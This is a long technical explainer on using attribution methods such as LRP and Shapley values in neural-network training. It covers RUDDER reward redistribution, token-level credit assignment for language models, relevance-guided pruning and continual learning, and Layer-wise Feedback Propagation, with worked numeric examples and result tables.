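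1. Collect completed episodes and their returns.
2. Train a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence step by step and stores information in memory cells, to predict the return from the states and actions.
3. Use an attribution method to divide the prediction among the steps.
4. Train the agent with these shares as its rewards, and add a correction at the end for any error in the prediction.

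The simplest way to divide the prediction is to have the LSTM predict the final return at every step, and to reward each step with the change in that prediction. In this example, the prediction starts from 0:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Reward for the step | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |

The step rewards add up to the last prediction, 1.0. If the actual return is 0.8, a correction of −0.2 after the last step makes the totals match.

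Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the optimal policies stay the same if the new rewards add up to the original return in every episode, because every policy then has the same expected return as before. The correction keeps the optimal policies the same even when the LSTM predicts badly.

Like conservation in LRP, the condition is weak. Giving the whole return to the first step would also satisfy it, but would not help the agent learn. The ideal redistribution leaves no further reward to expect after each step, so that the agent can judge an action by its average immediate reward. If q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, the expected reward for step t must then be

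q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

Part of this difference may be luck, because the environment may have moved to a favourable state by chance. But the subtracted term depends on the past and is on average the same for every action available in the present state, so the comparison between those actions stays correct.

Another difficulty is that later states often record earlier successes. If an agent needs a key to open a door, every state after it picks up the key includes the key. A network could then predict the return from the last state alone and give no credit to picking up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore gave the LSTM the differences between successive states. The key appears in these differences only at the step where the agent picks it up, so the LSTM has to remember that step.

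### Using LRP in an LSTM

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered three attribution methods for step 3: differences between predictions, integrated gradients and LRP. They rejected sensitivity because it can miss what an action contributed.

The difference between two successive predictions depends only on what has happened up to that step, and errors common to both predictions cancel. Integrated gradients and LRP can work from a single prediction at the end of the episode, but a step's share of the reward then also depends on what happened later. The same action in the same state can therefore get different rewards in different episodes, which adds noise. For these reasons the researchers preferred differences between predictions, and used them in their three main artificial tasks and in all the Atari games. They used LRP only in an additional task about charging and discharging.

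The usual LRP rules divide a weighted sum, but an LSTM also multiplies activations. In a simple version without forgetting, the memory c changes as follows:

c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t · z_t

The signal z_t carries new information, and the gate i_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of it enters the memory. The rule for their product gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, in effect treating the gate as a weight. If the memory starts at zero and its final content is the predicted return, the relevance of step t is i_t · z_t. A memory that gains 0.2, 0, 0.7, 0 and 0.1 gives the step rewards in the table above.

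The methods can give different results when an event matters only because it opens a gate. Suppose that picking up a key opens a gate that later lets the signal for a door into the memory. The rule gives all the credit to the door and none to the key, while the predicted return may already rise when the agent picks up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that giving gates no relevance can cause inconsistencies.

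Other rules give the gate half the relevance, or divide it in proportion to the two activations. The proportional rule fails badly when the signal is negative. If the gate is 0.5 and the signal is −0.4, their product is −0.2 and their sum is 0.1. If the relevance to be divided is −0.2, the gate gets −1 and the signal gets 0.8, even though the signal made the product negative.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues compared these rules on a task with known answers. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with one hidden unit, to subtract one number in a sequence from another and ignore the rest. A correct method should give the subtracted number a score that falls with its size, the number it is subtracted from a score that rises with its size, and the other steps a score of zero.

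They also removed up to three words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, starting with the most relevant, and measured how much accuracy a sentiment classifier lost. In the last column below, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of removing the words that most reduced the probability of the correct class when occluded one at a time.

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two correct steps | Word removal |
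|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% | 97 |
| LRP, half each | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% | −3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% | 15 |
| Input times gradient | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% | 66 |
| Setting inputs to zero | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% | 96 |

Some of these researchers had proposed the signal rule in 2017, but the correct answers in the subtraction task do not depend on any attribution method. Setting inputs to zero probably did poorly on this task because the LSTMs were never trained on sequences with one of the two numbers missing. Arras and colleagues report that RUDDER used the half and proportional rules, which did poorly on standard LSTMs. Those results may not apply to the LSTMs designed for LRP in RUDDER, because signals could only add to their memory.

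### Results on artificial tasks and Atari games

In the artificial task Trace-Back, an agent moves around a grid and only its first two moves matter. The correct pair loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other pair earns 50 immediately. The table gives the number of episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best possible return, averaged over 100 trials.

| Method | Delay of 6 steps | Delay of 20 steps |
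|---|---|---|
| RUDDER, two versions | 727 and 996 | 1,049 and 1,159 |
| Look-back advice, best version | 4,036 | 35,852 |
| SARSA(λ) | 8,682 | 273,061 |
| Q(λ) | 14,720 | 186,874 |

SARSA(λ) and Q(λ) are temporal-difference methods that also update earlier steps, and look-back advice adds extra rewards to guide the agent. RUDDER hardly slowed as the delay grew. But its developers designed the artificial tasks to expose the weaknesses of the other methods, so the size of its advantage is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on ordinary problems.

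On 52 Atari games, they added RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Both versions trained on 200 million frames per game, with three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had a higher final score on 29. The gains were large on the four games the researchers selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
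|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |

In Seaquest, RUDDER rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill its oxygen. But it lowered the final score in other games, from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero, where the LSTM rewarded irrelevant events. Although RUDDER preserved the optimal policy, this did not guarantee that the agent would get closer to that policy in the available time. Scores fell even though the Atari version mixed the new rewards with the original ones and gave the new ones less weight when the LSTM's predictions were poor.

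### From game steps to tokens

Language models have a similar problem. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train reasoning models, compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this gives every token in an answer the same credit, whether it is part of the decisive step or filler.

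*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a reward model's score among the tokens, phrases or sentences of an answer. The reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores versions of the answer with some of these parts blanked out. Suppose the first of two sentences scores 0.6 alone, the second scores 0.1 alone, and both together score 1. The Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25. Differences between successive scores would give 0.6 and 0.4, because they are calculated by adding the sentences only in the order they appear.

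Exact Shapley values need a score for every combination, or more than a million scores for 20 sentences. Cao and colleagues reduce the number by grouping tokens into larger units and using an approximation that respects the structure of the text. Their rewards also add up to the original score, and they prove that the optimal policy is unchanged. They report faster learning and higher final reward in sentiment control, summarization and instruction following than with a single reward at the end or with credit based on attention weights. Attention weights, which set how much a transformer draws on each token, are never negative, so they cannot show that a phrase lowered the score. The higher reward does not by itself show that people would prefer the answers, and the reward model may score text with blanks unreliably.

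Token scores can be computed from gradients with less computation. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and multiplies each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) by the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's decision. A softmax turns these scores into positive shares of the reward. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 become shares of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a token that counted against the decision still gets a small share with the same sign as the others. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts each token with the reward for its whole reasoning step and adds an adjustment based on the attribution scores, which limits the effect of errors in those scores.

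Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) adapted RUDDER to written reasoning in *RREDCoT*, using the language model in place of the LSTM. Without generating additional text, they divide the reasoning into segments and measure how much each one changes the model's probabilities of producing a known correct answer and a reference solution. The estimates can be misleading if the model is following a different valid solution, because good progress may then make the reference solution less likely.

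Ielanskyi and colleagues also distinguish credit assignment from attribution, because only credit assignment uses information about the reward. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) is even further from explanation, since it weights each token by how much an update at that token is predicted to raise the reward.

Researchers disagree about how to use the scores. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces how information flows through attention and gives more credit to the tokens that contribute most to the answer. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) instead gives smaller weights to tokens with high counterfactual sensitivity, while keeping the total credit the same. The two measures differ, but the opposite choices show that a token's influence alone does not determine how strongly training should reinforce it.

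### How the weights change

All these methods assign credit to time steps or pieces of text, but gradients still determine how each neuron's weights change. In a basic policy-gradient update, the credit for a step multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken at that step.

Suppose the output of the example network sets the probability of an action. The derivatives of the output with respect to the three output weights are the activations 4, 3 and 0. If the step's credit is 0.7 instead of 0.1, each weight changes seven times as much, but the ratio of the changes is still 4 to 3 to 0. The update does not use the neurons' contributions, which are 4, −3 and 0. Even in the task where RUDDER used LRP, Arjona-Medina and colleagues trained the LSTM with Adam, a form of gradient descent, and used the relevance only to set the agent's rewards.

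## From 2019: relevance scores that decide which neurons to prune, protect or update

In RUDDER, attribution set the rewards and the gradient changed the weights. Attribution can also be applied to the network itself, to choose which neurons to delete, which to protect from further training, and which to weight more or less heavily in an update. Any learning still happens by gradient descent. These uses test the scores in a way that heatmaps don't, because a bad choice of neurons lowers accuracy.

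### Removing the least relevant units

Pruning removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, used LRP to choose the parts. Their procedure for image classifiers has five steps:

1. Run a few reference examples of the target task through the network.
2. For each example, give the correct class a relevance of 1 and propagate it backwards. Starting from 1 instead of the class score gives every example equal weight.
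3. Add up the relevance within each filter and average over the examples.
4. Remove the filters with the lowest averages, 5% of the original number at a time.
5. Retrain the network if there are enough data, then repeat until it reaches a chosen size or loses too much accuracy.

They used the z-plus rule in every layer and compared it with three other scores. The first was the size of a unit's weights, which needs no examples and takes much less computation than LRP. The second was the size of the gradient, and the third, the Taylor score, was the activation times the gradient of the loss. Both take about as much computation as LRP.

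On three artificial datasets with two inputs each, they removed 1,000 of a network's 3,000 hidden neurons and repeated the test 50 times. Pruning by weight size preserved accuracy best when there was only one reference example per class. LRP was best with five or more, and even with 200, the gradient and Taylor scores preserved less accuracy than LRP.

Pruning by LRP and pruning by weight size often left networks with similar accuracy, but the two methods ranked neurons differently. At most 10% of the first 250 neurons to be removed were the same under both. A network with many spare neurons can lose either set, so successful pruning doesn't prove that a score has identified *the* unimportant neurons.

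The choice of reference examples also affected the ranking of individual neurons more than the outcome. With different sets of ten examples per class, more than 92% of LRP's top 250 neurons stayed the same, compared with about half for the Taylor score. But the complete LRP rankings had a correlation of only about 0.15, so the scores were stable enough to identify a group of neurons to keep, though not to rank each neuron reliably.

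Yeom and colleagues then pruned large image classifiers and retrained them after each step. The table gives test accuracies, in percent, on some of their datasets.

| Network and dataset | Filters removed | Unpruned | Weight size | Gradient | Taylor | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.6 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| VGG-16, Oxford Flower 102 | 70% | 82.3 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
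| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 91.0 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| ResNet-50, Scene 15 | 55% | 88.3 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| ResNet-50, Cats & Dogs | 60% | 98.4 | 97.0 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 98.0 |

LRP's lead was small on VGG-16 and larger on ResNet-50. The networks compared had the same number of filters, but they could still differ in speed. On Scene 15, the VGG-16 network pruned by LRP needed 6.9 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, while the one pruned by the Taylor score needed 4.7 billion, because LRP removed more filters near the output, where filters require fewer operations. Someone who prunes for speed might prefer the Taylor score despite its slightly lower accuracy.

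Without retraining, the gaps were much wider. Yeom and colleagues reduced ImageNet classifiers to three classes and computed the scores from ten images per class. On ResNet-50, pruning by LRP gave accuracy up to 30 percentage points higher than pruning by weight size and up to 52 points higher than pruning by the Taylor score. On VGG-16, LRP's largest lead over the Taylor score was about 10 points. Retraining hides much of the difference between scores because the remaining filters can compensate for the deleted ones.

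### The older score that nearly equals LRP-0

The Taylor score estimates how much the loss would change if a unit's activation fell to zero. It is the activation times the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation, usually with the sign ignored. In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation (proved in an earlier section). By the chain rule, the two scores differ only by a factor that is the same for every neuron, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output.

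In the example network, with a target of 3, that derivative is −2. Activation times the loss gradient is therefore −8 for a, 6 for b and 0 for c, or 8, 6 and 0 in absolute value. The LRP-0 scores of 4, −3 and 0 are half as large in absolute value, so both methods rank the neurons in the same order by absolute value.

Taylor and LRP scores can rank neurons differently when averaged over many examples. The derivative of the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, with respect to the correct class's logit is about −0.01 when the network gives that class a probability of 99%, but −0.5 when the probability is 50%. The Taylor score therefore gives far more weight to uncertain examples. If the network fits an example perfectly, all the Taylor scores for that example are zero, while LRP still distributes the output among the neurons. Biases, the logits of the other classes and any rescaling within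 layers can also make the rankings differ.

Yeom and colleagues used the z-plus rule rather than LRP-0, so their method's advantage over the Taylor score could come from that rule, the equal weighting of examples or the way they normalised the other scores. Their experiments don't separate these causes.

Other results suggest that activation times gradient is hard to beat. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that it predicted the effect of removing a filter better than conductance did. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) pruned attention heads, the units in a transformer that determine which tokens draw information from which others. Its attribution score, computed on 200 held-out examples, performed about as well as the Taylor score, and both beat a score based on the change in accuracy when a head is absent. The heads with high attribution scores were roughly the same across datasets, so in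 that case the choice of examples made little difference.

### Choosing the rule by pruning with it

In *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) optimised the choice of LRP rules for pruning. They divided each network into four groups of layers, tried different rules in each group, and selected the combination that kept accuracy highest over 20 pruning rates from 0% to 95%. They did not retrain the pruned networks.

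The next table gives the largest percentage of units they could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy on three ImageNet classes. The figures are uncertain by about three percentage points. ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network and units | Optimised LRP | LRP tuned for heatmaps | Yeom's z-plus rule | Integrated gradients | Random |
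|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26 | 23 | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| ResNet-18, filters | 41 | 40 | 18 | 20 | 5 |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45 | 45 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| ViT-B-16, neurons in linear layers | 57 | 51 | 48 | 33 | 26 |
| ViT-B-16, attention heads | 66 | 51 | 44 | 39 | 47 |

For pruning attention heads, the z-plus rule was no better than random removal, and integrated gradients was worse. Rules tuned to produce good heatmaps also worked well for pruning the convolutional networks, but they did much worse than the best option on the transformer.

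LRP-epsilon, applied throughout the network, was among the good settings for the convolutional networks and reached 64% on attention heads. Its heatmaps are noisy, but Hatefi and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers have less noise and that summing the scores within a filter removes more of it. In a ReLU network, LRP-epsilon with a small ε is close to activation times the gradient of the class score. The table doesn't include that product or weight size, so it doesn't show that pruning a convolutional network requires anything more elaborate. Hatefi and colleagues left out weight size because Yeom and colleagues had already found it much worse.

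They also found that keeping negative relevance and removing the units closest to zero first worked better. In the example network, this order removes c first and keeps b, whereas under the z-plus rule the two would be equally expendable.

The reference examples determine which task the pruned network can still do. For instance, relevance for the two corgi classes identifies a part of the network that recognises corgis, and pruning removes much of the rest. Most of the high percentages in the table depend on narrowing the task in this way. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Hatefi and colleagues could remove only a few percent of the filters from ResNet-18 or VGG-16 without a meaningful loss, but about 20% of the units from the vision transformer. The number of examples mattered less. Ten per class were enough for ResNet-18, and the transformer's results hardly depended on the number.

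Relevance can also guide quantisation, which saves memory by rounding weights to a few possible values. Rounding by size alone turns small weights into zeros, even though a small weight can contribute more than a large one. For example, a weight of 0.1 that receives an activation of 50 contributes 5, while a weight of 1 that receives an activation of 2 contributes 2. A relevance score can mark the first weight for more careful rounding. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) reviews this work and reports that compression can preserve accuracy better when it is based on relevance rather than weight size. It also describes a method that prunes the network and uses different numbers of bits for different parts of it.

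### Pruning language models

Most methods that prune by attribution remove whole neurons, filters or heads. Removing scattered individual weights leaves large matrices full of zeros, which save little computation without special hardware, as *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) explains. That paper scores the neurons of a pretrained language model separately for each task. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) brought LRP-based pruning to large language models in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, and also used it to find circuits and correct particular behaviours.

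A more direct approach is to switch off, or ablate, each attention head in turn and measure the rise in the loss. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. At 10% to 20% pruning, ablation gave better accuracy in most tests than Wanda, a quick-to-compute score that multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations it receives. The relative gain was as high as 61% on a set of science questions.

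Computing relevance scores for a language model also requires choosing which tokens the scores should explain. Mishra (2026) tested this choice in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, using models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. Mishra scored each attention head by how much the loss rose when the head's output was replaced by its average value, then removed about 12% to 15% of the heads.

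When heads are scored on the final answer, the loss is almost zero whichever head is missing, because the reasoning usually states the answer already and the model can copy it. On two models with 1.5 billion parameters, pruning by this score left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 percentage points lower than pruning by a score computed on the reasoning tokens. The difference had the same direction in all five samples of reference problems. On two 7-billion-parameter models the result was uncertain, partly because Mishra used only three samples. Pruning by weight size at the same rate left all four models with almost no correct answers.

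Mishra also tried to score individual MLP neurons in one of the smaller models. Removing one neuron typically had an effect smaller than the numerical rounding error. Rankings of single neurons computed from two halves of the reference data had a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. The sum of single-neuron scores also did not predict the effect of removing a group. The sum was negative for all 50 groups of 100 neurons, but removing the whole group raised the loss for 45 of them.

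These results count against detailed rankings of typical neurons, but not against every neuron score. Removing the 1% of neurons with the highest scores raised the loss by 0.70, while removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085. The scores were gradient approximations that correlated only 0.65 with true ablation, so some of the disagreement may come from the approximation. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons could reproduce subject–verb agreement, a much narrower behaviour than solving word problems.

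### Protecting what a network has learned

When a network learns one task after another, the gradient for the new task often overwrites weights that the old task needs. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Ede, Baghdadlian and colleagues (2022), in *Explain to Not Forget*, turned pruning into a way to prevent it:

1. After training on a task, use LRP on a small set of its examples to rank the hidden units.
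2. Temporarily remove the least relevant units until accuracy falls by 2%.
3. Restore the removed units, and set the learning rate of the others to zero.
4. Train on the next task, which can change only the restored units, and repeat.

The experiments used the LRP-epsilon rule in fully connected layers and the z-plus rule in convolutional layers. Each task had its own output layer, and the network was always told which task it was doing. This setup makes forgetting easier to avoid.

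On six successive groups of 100 ImageNet classes, freezing raised mean accuracy by 35 percentage points over ordinary training. On ten tasks that each scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits differently, it lowered mean accuracy from 77% to 75%, because the small network soon ran out of free units. The following results come from Adience, a collection of face photographs labelled by age group. In the first two rows, the researchers split the age groups into two tasks. In the third, the network learned ImageNet before Adience. The arrows show accuracy on the old task before and after training on the new one.

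| Tasks | Old task, ordinary training | Old task, with freezing | New task, ordinary training | New task, with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, then older age groups | 64.4 → 18.7 | 62.5 → 62.9 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| Alternating age groups | 68.3 → 52.7 | 70.9 → 70.1 | 80.4 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet, then Adience | 71.5 → 51.5 | 71.5 → 69.1 | 51.0 | 44.7 |

Freezing protected the old task but made the new one harder to learn. The network kept for ImageNet contained about 73% of the units, and freezing that many might reduce forgetting regardless of how they were chosen. Ede and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary training, not with freezing random units, units with large weights or units with large gradients. The results therefore show that freezing works, but not that LRP is needed. They also took the reference examples from the test data and used test accuracy to decide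 when to stop removing units, which may slightly favour their method.

Low relevance doesn't guarantee that a unit is safe to retrain. Neuron c in the example network has a relevance of zero because it is off, so removing it is harmless, and this method would let new training change it. But if training on a new task changed its incoming weights so that its activation on the old input became 1, the old output would rise from 1 to 3.

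The usual alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), protects individual weights. It measures each weight's importance by its Fisher information, the average squared derivative of the log-probability of the network's answer with respect to that weight. During later training, it adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = (λ/2) · Σ_i F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the weight's value after the old task, F_i is its Fisher information, and λ sets the strength of protection. The score measures how sensitive the answer is to the weight rather than how much the weight contributed to it.

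Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, use LRP to score individual weights instead. When an activation is multiplied by a weight, their rule gives each half of the relevance. They scale the weight scores so that the largest in each matrix has an absolute value of 1, average the highest values over examples that the model got right, and take the maximum over all earlier tasks. They then set negative values to zero. If the result for a weight is R, they multiply its gradient on the new task by 1 − R.

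The half shares for the output weights in the example network are 2, −1.5 and 0. The next table uses this one example as the old task, with the Fisher information computed by treating the output as the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1.

| Weight from | Contribution | Fisher information | Share of the new gradient that Liu's rule lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 16 | 0 |
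| b | −3 | 9 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Liu's rule freezes a's weight but doesn't protect b's, because b's relevance is negative. Moving b's weight from −1 to −0.5 would raise the old output from 1 to 2.5. The rule also wouldn't protect a weight of zero from a very active neuron, because that weight contributes nothing, even though its Fisher information would be high. So in theory Fisher information fits this purpose better, although neither score protects c.

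Even so, the experiments favoured LRP. The table gives average scores over all tasks at the end of training. Concept-1K has ten tasks. Liu and colleagues took seven more from TRACE, which includes summarising meetings and completing code.

| Model and tasks | No protection | EWC | Replaying old examples | Freezing lower layers | LRP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Concept-1K | 5.87 | 0.10 | 7.57 | 6.17 | 7.92 |
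| Llama 3.2 3B, Concept-1K | 13.75 | 13.33 | 13.58 | 13.37 | 16.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TRACE | 36.45 | 22.68 | 33.36 | 33.05 | 41.99 |

Liu and colleagues say that their method gave the best result on nine of the ten GPT-2 tasks, but their table shows five wins and a tie. They attribute EWC's poor results to unreliable estimates of Fisher information. But with GPT-2, EWC scored 0.24 on the last task, which the model had just been trained on, while training without protection scored 10.58. The model seems to have failed to learn anything with EWC, possibly because the penalty was too strong, so the result is weak evidence about which way of scoring weights finds the important ones.

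The two methods also use their scores differently, since one adds a penalty and the other scales the gradient. The experiments don't try Fisher information, weight size or a plain gradient in Liu's scaling rule, which would separate the effect of the score from that of the rule. The effect of scaling also depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so first multiplying the gradient by a constant such as 0.5 has almost no effect on the update.

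Liu and colleagues compute the scores on separate copies of the model, each trained on one task. They found that the most important weights for two tasks overlapped little between these copies, but much more in a model trained on one task and then the other. Using scores from the copies may therefore protect weights that the model in use no longer relies on.

### Changing which features an update uses

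Relevance can also change the features that a network trains on, for example by scaling the relevances to between −1 and 1 and multiplying each activation by 1 plus its relevance. In the example network, the scaled relevances are 1, −0.75 and 0, so the activations 4, 3 and 0 become 8, 0.75 and 0. The ratio of the updates to the output weights of a and b rises from 4 to 3 to about 11 to 1, which concentrates training on the feature that already supports the output.

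Guided dropout does the opposite. During training, it switches off the most relevant neurons more often than the others, rather than choosing purely at random, so that the network has to learn other ways to reach the answer. Neuron a would be off most often. The first method suits a network that relies on the right features, and guided dropout suits one that relies on too few. The relevance scores don't show which kind of network it is. Showing that relevance adds anything also requires a comparison with masks based on activation or on the plain gradient.

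Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, looked for classifiers that use accidental features of their training data. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The researchers automatically group the heatmaps of many images, so that a person can check a few groups for suspicious patterns instead of inspecting thousands of images. They can then model an unwanted feature as a direction in a layer's activations by training a linear classifier to separate images that have the feature from images that don't.

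One of their corrections suppresses the activations along that direction and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The other adds the feature to training images of every class and continues training, so the feature no longer helps distinguish the classes. Attribution helps find the problem, and the linear classifier or the altered data is then used to correct it. The simplest alternative is to delete the affected images and retrain from scratch, but Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards useful features, and that fine-tuning is preferable when the original training was very expensive.

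Other researchers add a term to the loss that penalises high attribution in regions a person has marked as irrelevant, so gradient descent changes the weights to reduce both the errors and the unwanted attribution. Anders and colleagues warn that this may change only the explanation, because other work has shown that someone can alter a model to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. So a lower attribution score after such training is not enough to show that the network has stopped using the feature. Removing the feature from test images and measuring the change in the output is a more direct check.

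## 2023 to 2025: training a network by propagating reward with relevance rules

*Layer-wise Feedback Propagation* (Weber, Berend and colleagues, 2023) introduced LFP, which replaces the gradient descent that changed the weights in all the uses of relevance described so far. LFP gives each output of a network a reward, uses LRP to divide the reward among the neurons and connections, and strengthens or weakens each connection according to its share. The revised version, *Efficient and Flexible Neural Network Training Through Layer-Wise Feedback Propagation* (2025), has more experiments and a stronger theorem, which shows that in ReLU networks the basic form of LFP is gradient descent with a different step size for each weight.

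### From rewards to weight changes

For each training example, LFP takes four steps:

1. Run the network forwards and store every activation.
2. Give each output c an initial reward r_c, which depends on how good that output was.
3. Pass the rewards backwards with LRP-0. The connection from neuron i to neuron j gets the local reward r_ij = (z_ij / z_j) r_j, and neuron i gets the sum of the local rewards of its outgoing connections. Biases count as weights from a unit whose activation is always 1.
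4. Add η · |w_ij| a_i r_j / z_j to each weight, where η is the learning rate.

Step 4 changes each weight by its local reward multiplied by the weight's sign, so a positive local reward moves the weight away from zero and a negative one moves it towards zero. This prevents the mistake described in the first section, where lowering b's weight because its score was negative made the output worse. If the output of the example network gets a reward of 0.5, the connection from b gets a local reward of −1.5. Because b's weight is negative, it changes by +1.5, which weakens the connection and raises the output.

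The effect of a reward at an output also depends on the sign of that output's current value, so a positive reward makes a positive output larger and a negative output more negative.

LRP-0 can handle skip connections, which add an earlier activation to a later one, because it can divide reward among the terms of any sum. If the two terms are 3 and 1, they get 75% and 25% of the reward.

Batch normalisation is harder to handle. It subtracts a unit's average over a batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. If an activation of 4 has an average of 3, subtracting the average leaves 1. LRP-0 would then assign four times the incoming reward to the activation and minus three times to the subtracted average. To explain a trained network, researchers can merge a normalisation layer into the weights before it, but during training the averages change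 with every batch. The 2023 version of LFP excluded these layers, while the 2025 version has a separate rule for them. Weber and colleagues consider this rule promising but in need of further tests. In their experiments, networks with batch normalisation reached similar accuracy whether trained with LFP or gradient descent.

### Why the update is a rescaled gradient

Suppose the initial reward at each output is r_c = o_c · (−dL/do_c), where L is a loss. In a ReLU network with linear outputs, LFP-0 then changes each weight by

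−η · |w_ij| · dL/dw_ij

This is the gradient descent step multiplied by the size of the weight. The proof extends the earlier result that LRP-0 gives each neuron in a ReLU network a relevance equal to its activation times the derivative of the output.

- LFP starts from r_c instead of o_c, which multiplies all the relevance from output c by r_c / o_c = −dL/do_c. Adding up the outputs and applying the chain rule gives r_j = a_j · (−dL/da_j).
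- If neuron j is active, a_j equals z_j, so r_j / z_j = −dL/da_j. Multiplying this by the incoming activation a_i gives −dL/dw_ij, because an active ReLU has a slope of 1. The remaining factor in the update is |w_ij|.
- If neuron j is inactive, its reward is zero, and so is the derivative of the loss with respect to its incoming weights.

The same argument applies to the weights into the outputs, with o_c in place of a_j. The next table checks the result on the example network with a learning rate of 1 and −dL/do = 0.5, the value when the loss is half the squared error and the target is 1.5. The output is 1, so the initial reward is also 0.5, and the rewards of a, b and c are 2, −1.5 and 0.

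| Connection | Weight | Gradient descent step | LFP step |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to a | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x2 to a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 to b | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x2 to b | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| a to output | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b to output | −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| all connections of c | 1, −1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |

For example, the LFP step for the weight from x2 to b is |2| × 2 × (−1.5) / 3 = −2. With a more realistic learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient descent raises the output from 1 to about 1.18, and one step of LFP raises it to about 1.20.

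The reward of neuron j contains its activation, but dividing by z_j cancels it and leaves the ordinary derivative of the loss. The factor |w_ij| is the only part of the attribution left in the final update. For a ReLU network, backpropagation therefore gives the same update if each derivative is multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

The theorem also implies that a small enough LFP step changes the loss by about −η Σ |w_ij| (dL/dw_ij)², which is never positive. A contribution score alone does not guarantee this. The same result holds for a batch of examples, because |w_ij| is the same factor in every example's update. But LFP can stop where gradient descent would not, since the product |w_ij| · dL/dw_ij is zero when the weight is zero, even if the derivative is large.

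The 2023 version proved only that LFP and gradient descent change each weight in the same direction. The proof required non-negative outputs and used a first-order approximation in one step. The paper then cited convergence results for a method that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Those results don't apply directly to LFP, whose steps differ in size. The exact equality in the 2025 version avoids these problems.

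### Rewards that fade and rewards that don't

The backward pass in the proof works for any initial reward, as long as the output is not zero. The ratio r_c / o_c then replaces −dL/do_c, so it is easy to see which rewards let training converge.

A constant reward of 1 keeps increasing the output after the answer is right, because it is equivalent to an output signal of 1/o_c, which is 1 when the output is 1 and still 0.1 when the output is 10. When the output is 0.01, the signal is 100, and a single step may change the weights far too much.

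Weber and colleagues therefore used rewards that fade as the output improves. In the 2023 version, the reward is

r_c = o_c · (y_c − σ(o_c))

where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor in brackets is minus the derivative of a standard classification loss, binary cross-entropy. For the correct class, an output of 2 gets a reward of about 0.24 and an output of 5 gets about 0.03. An incorrect class with an output of 2 gets about −1.76.

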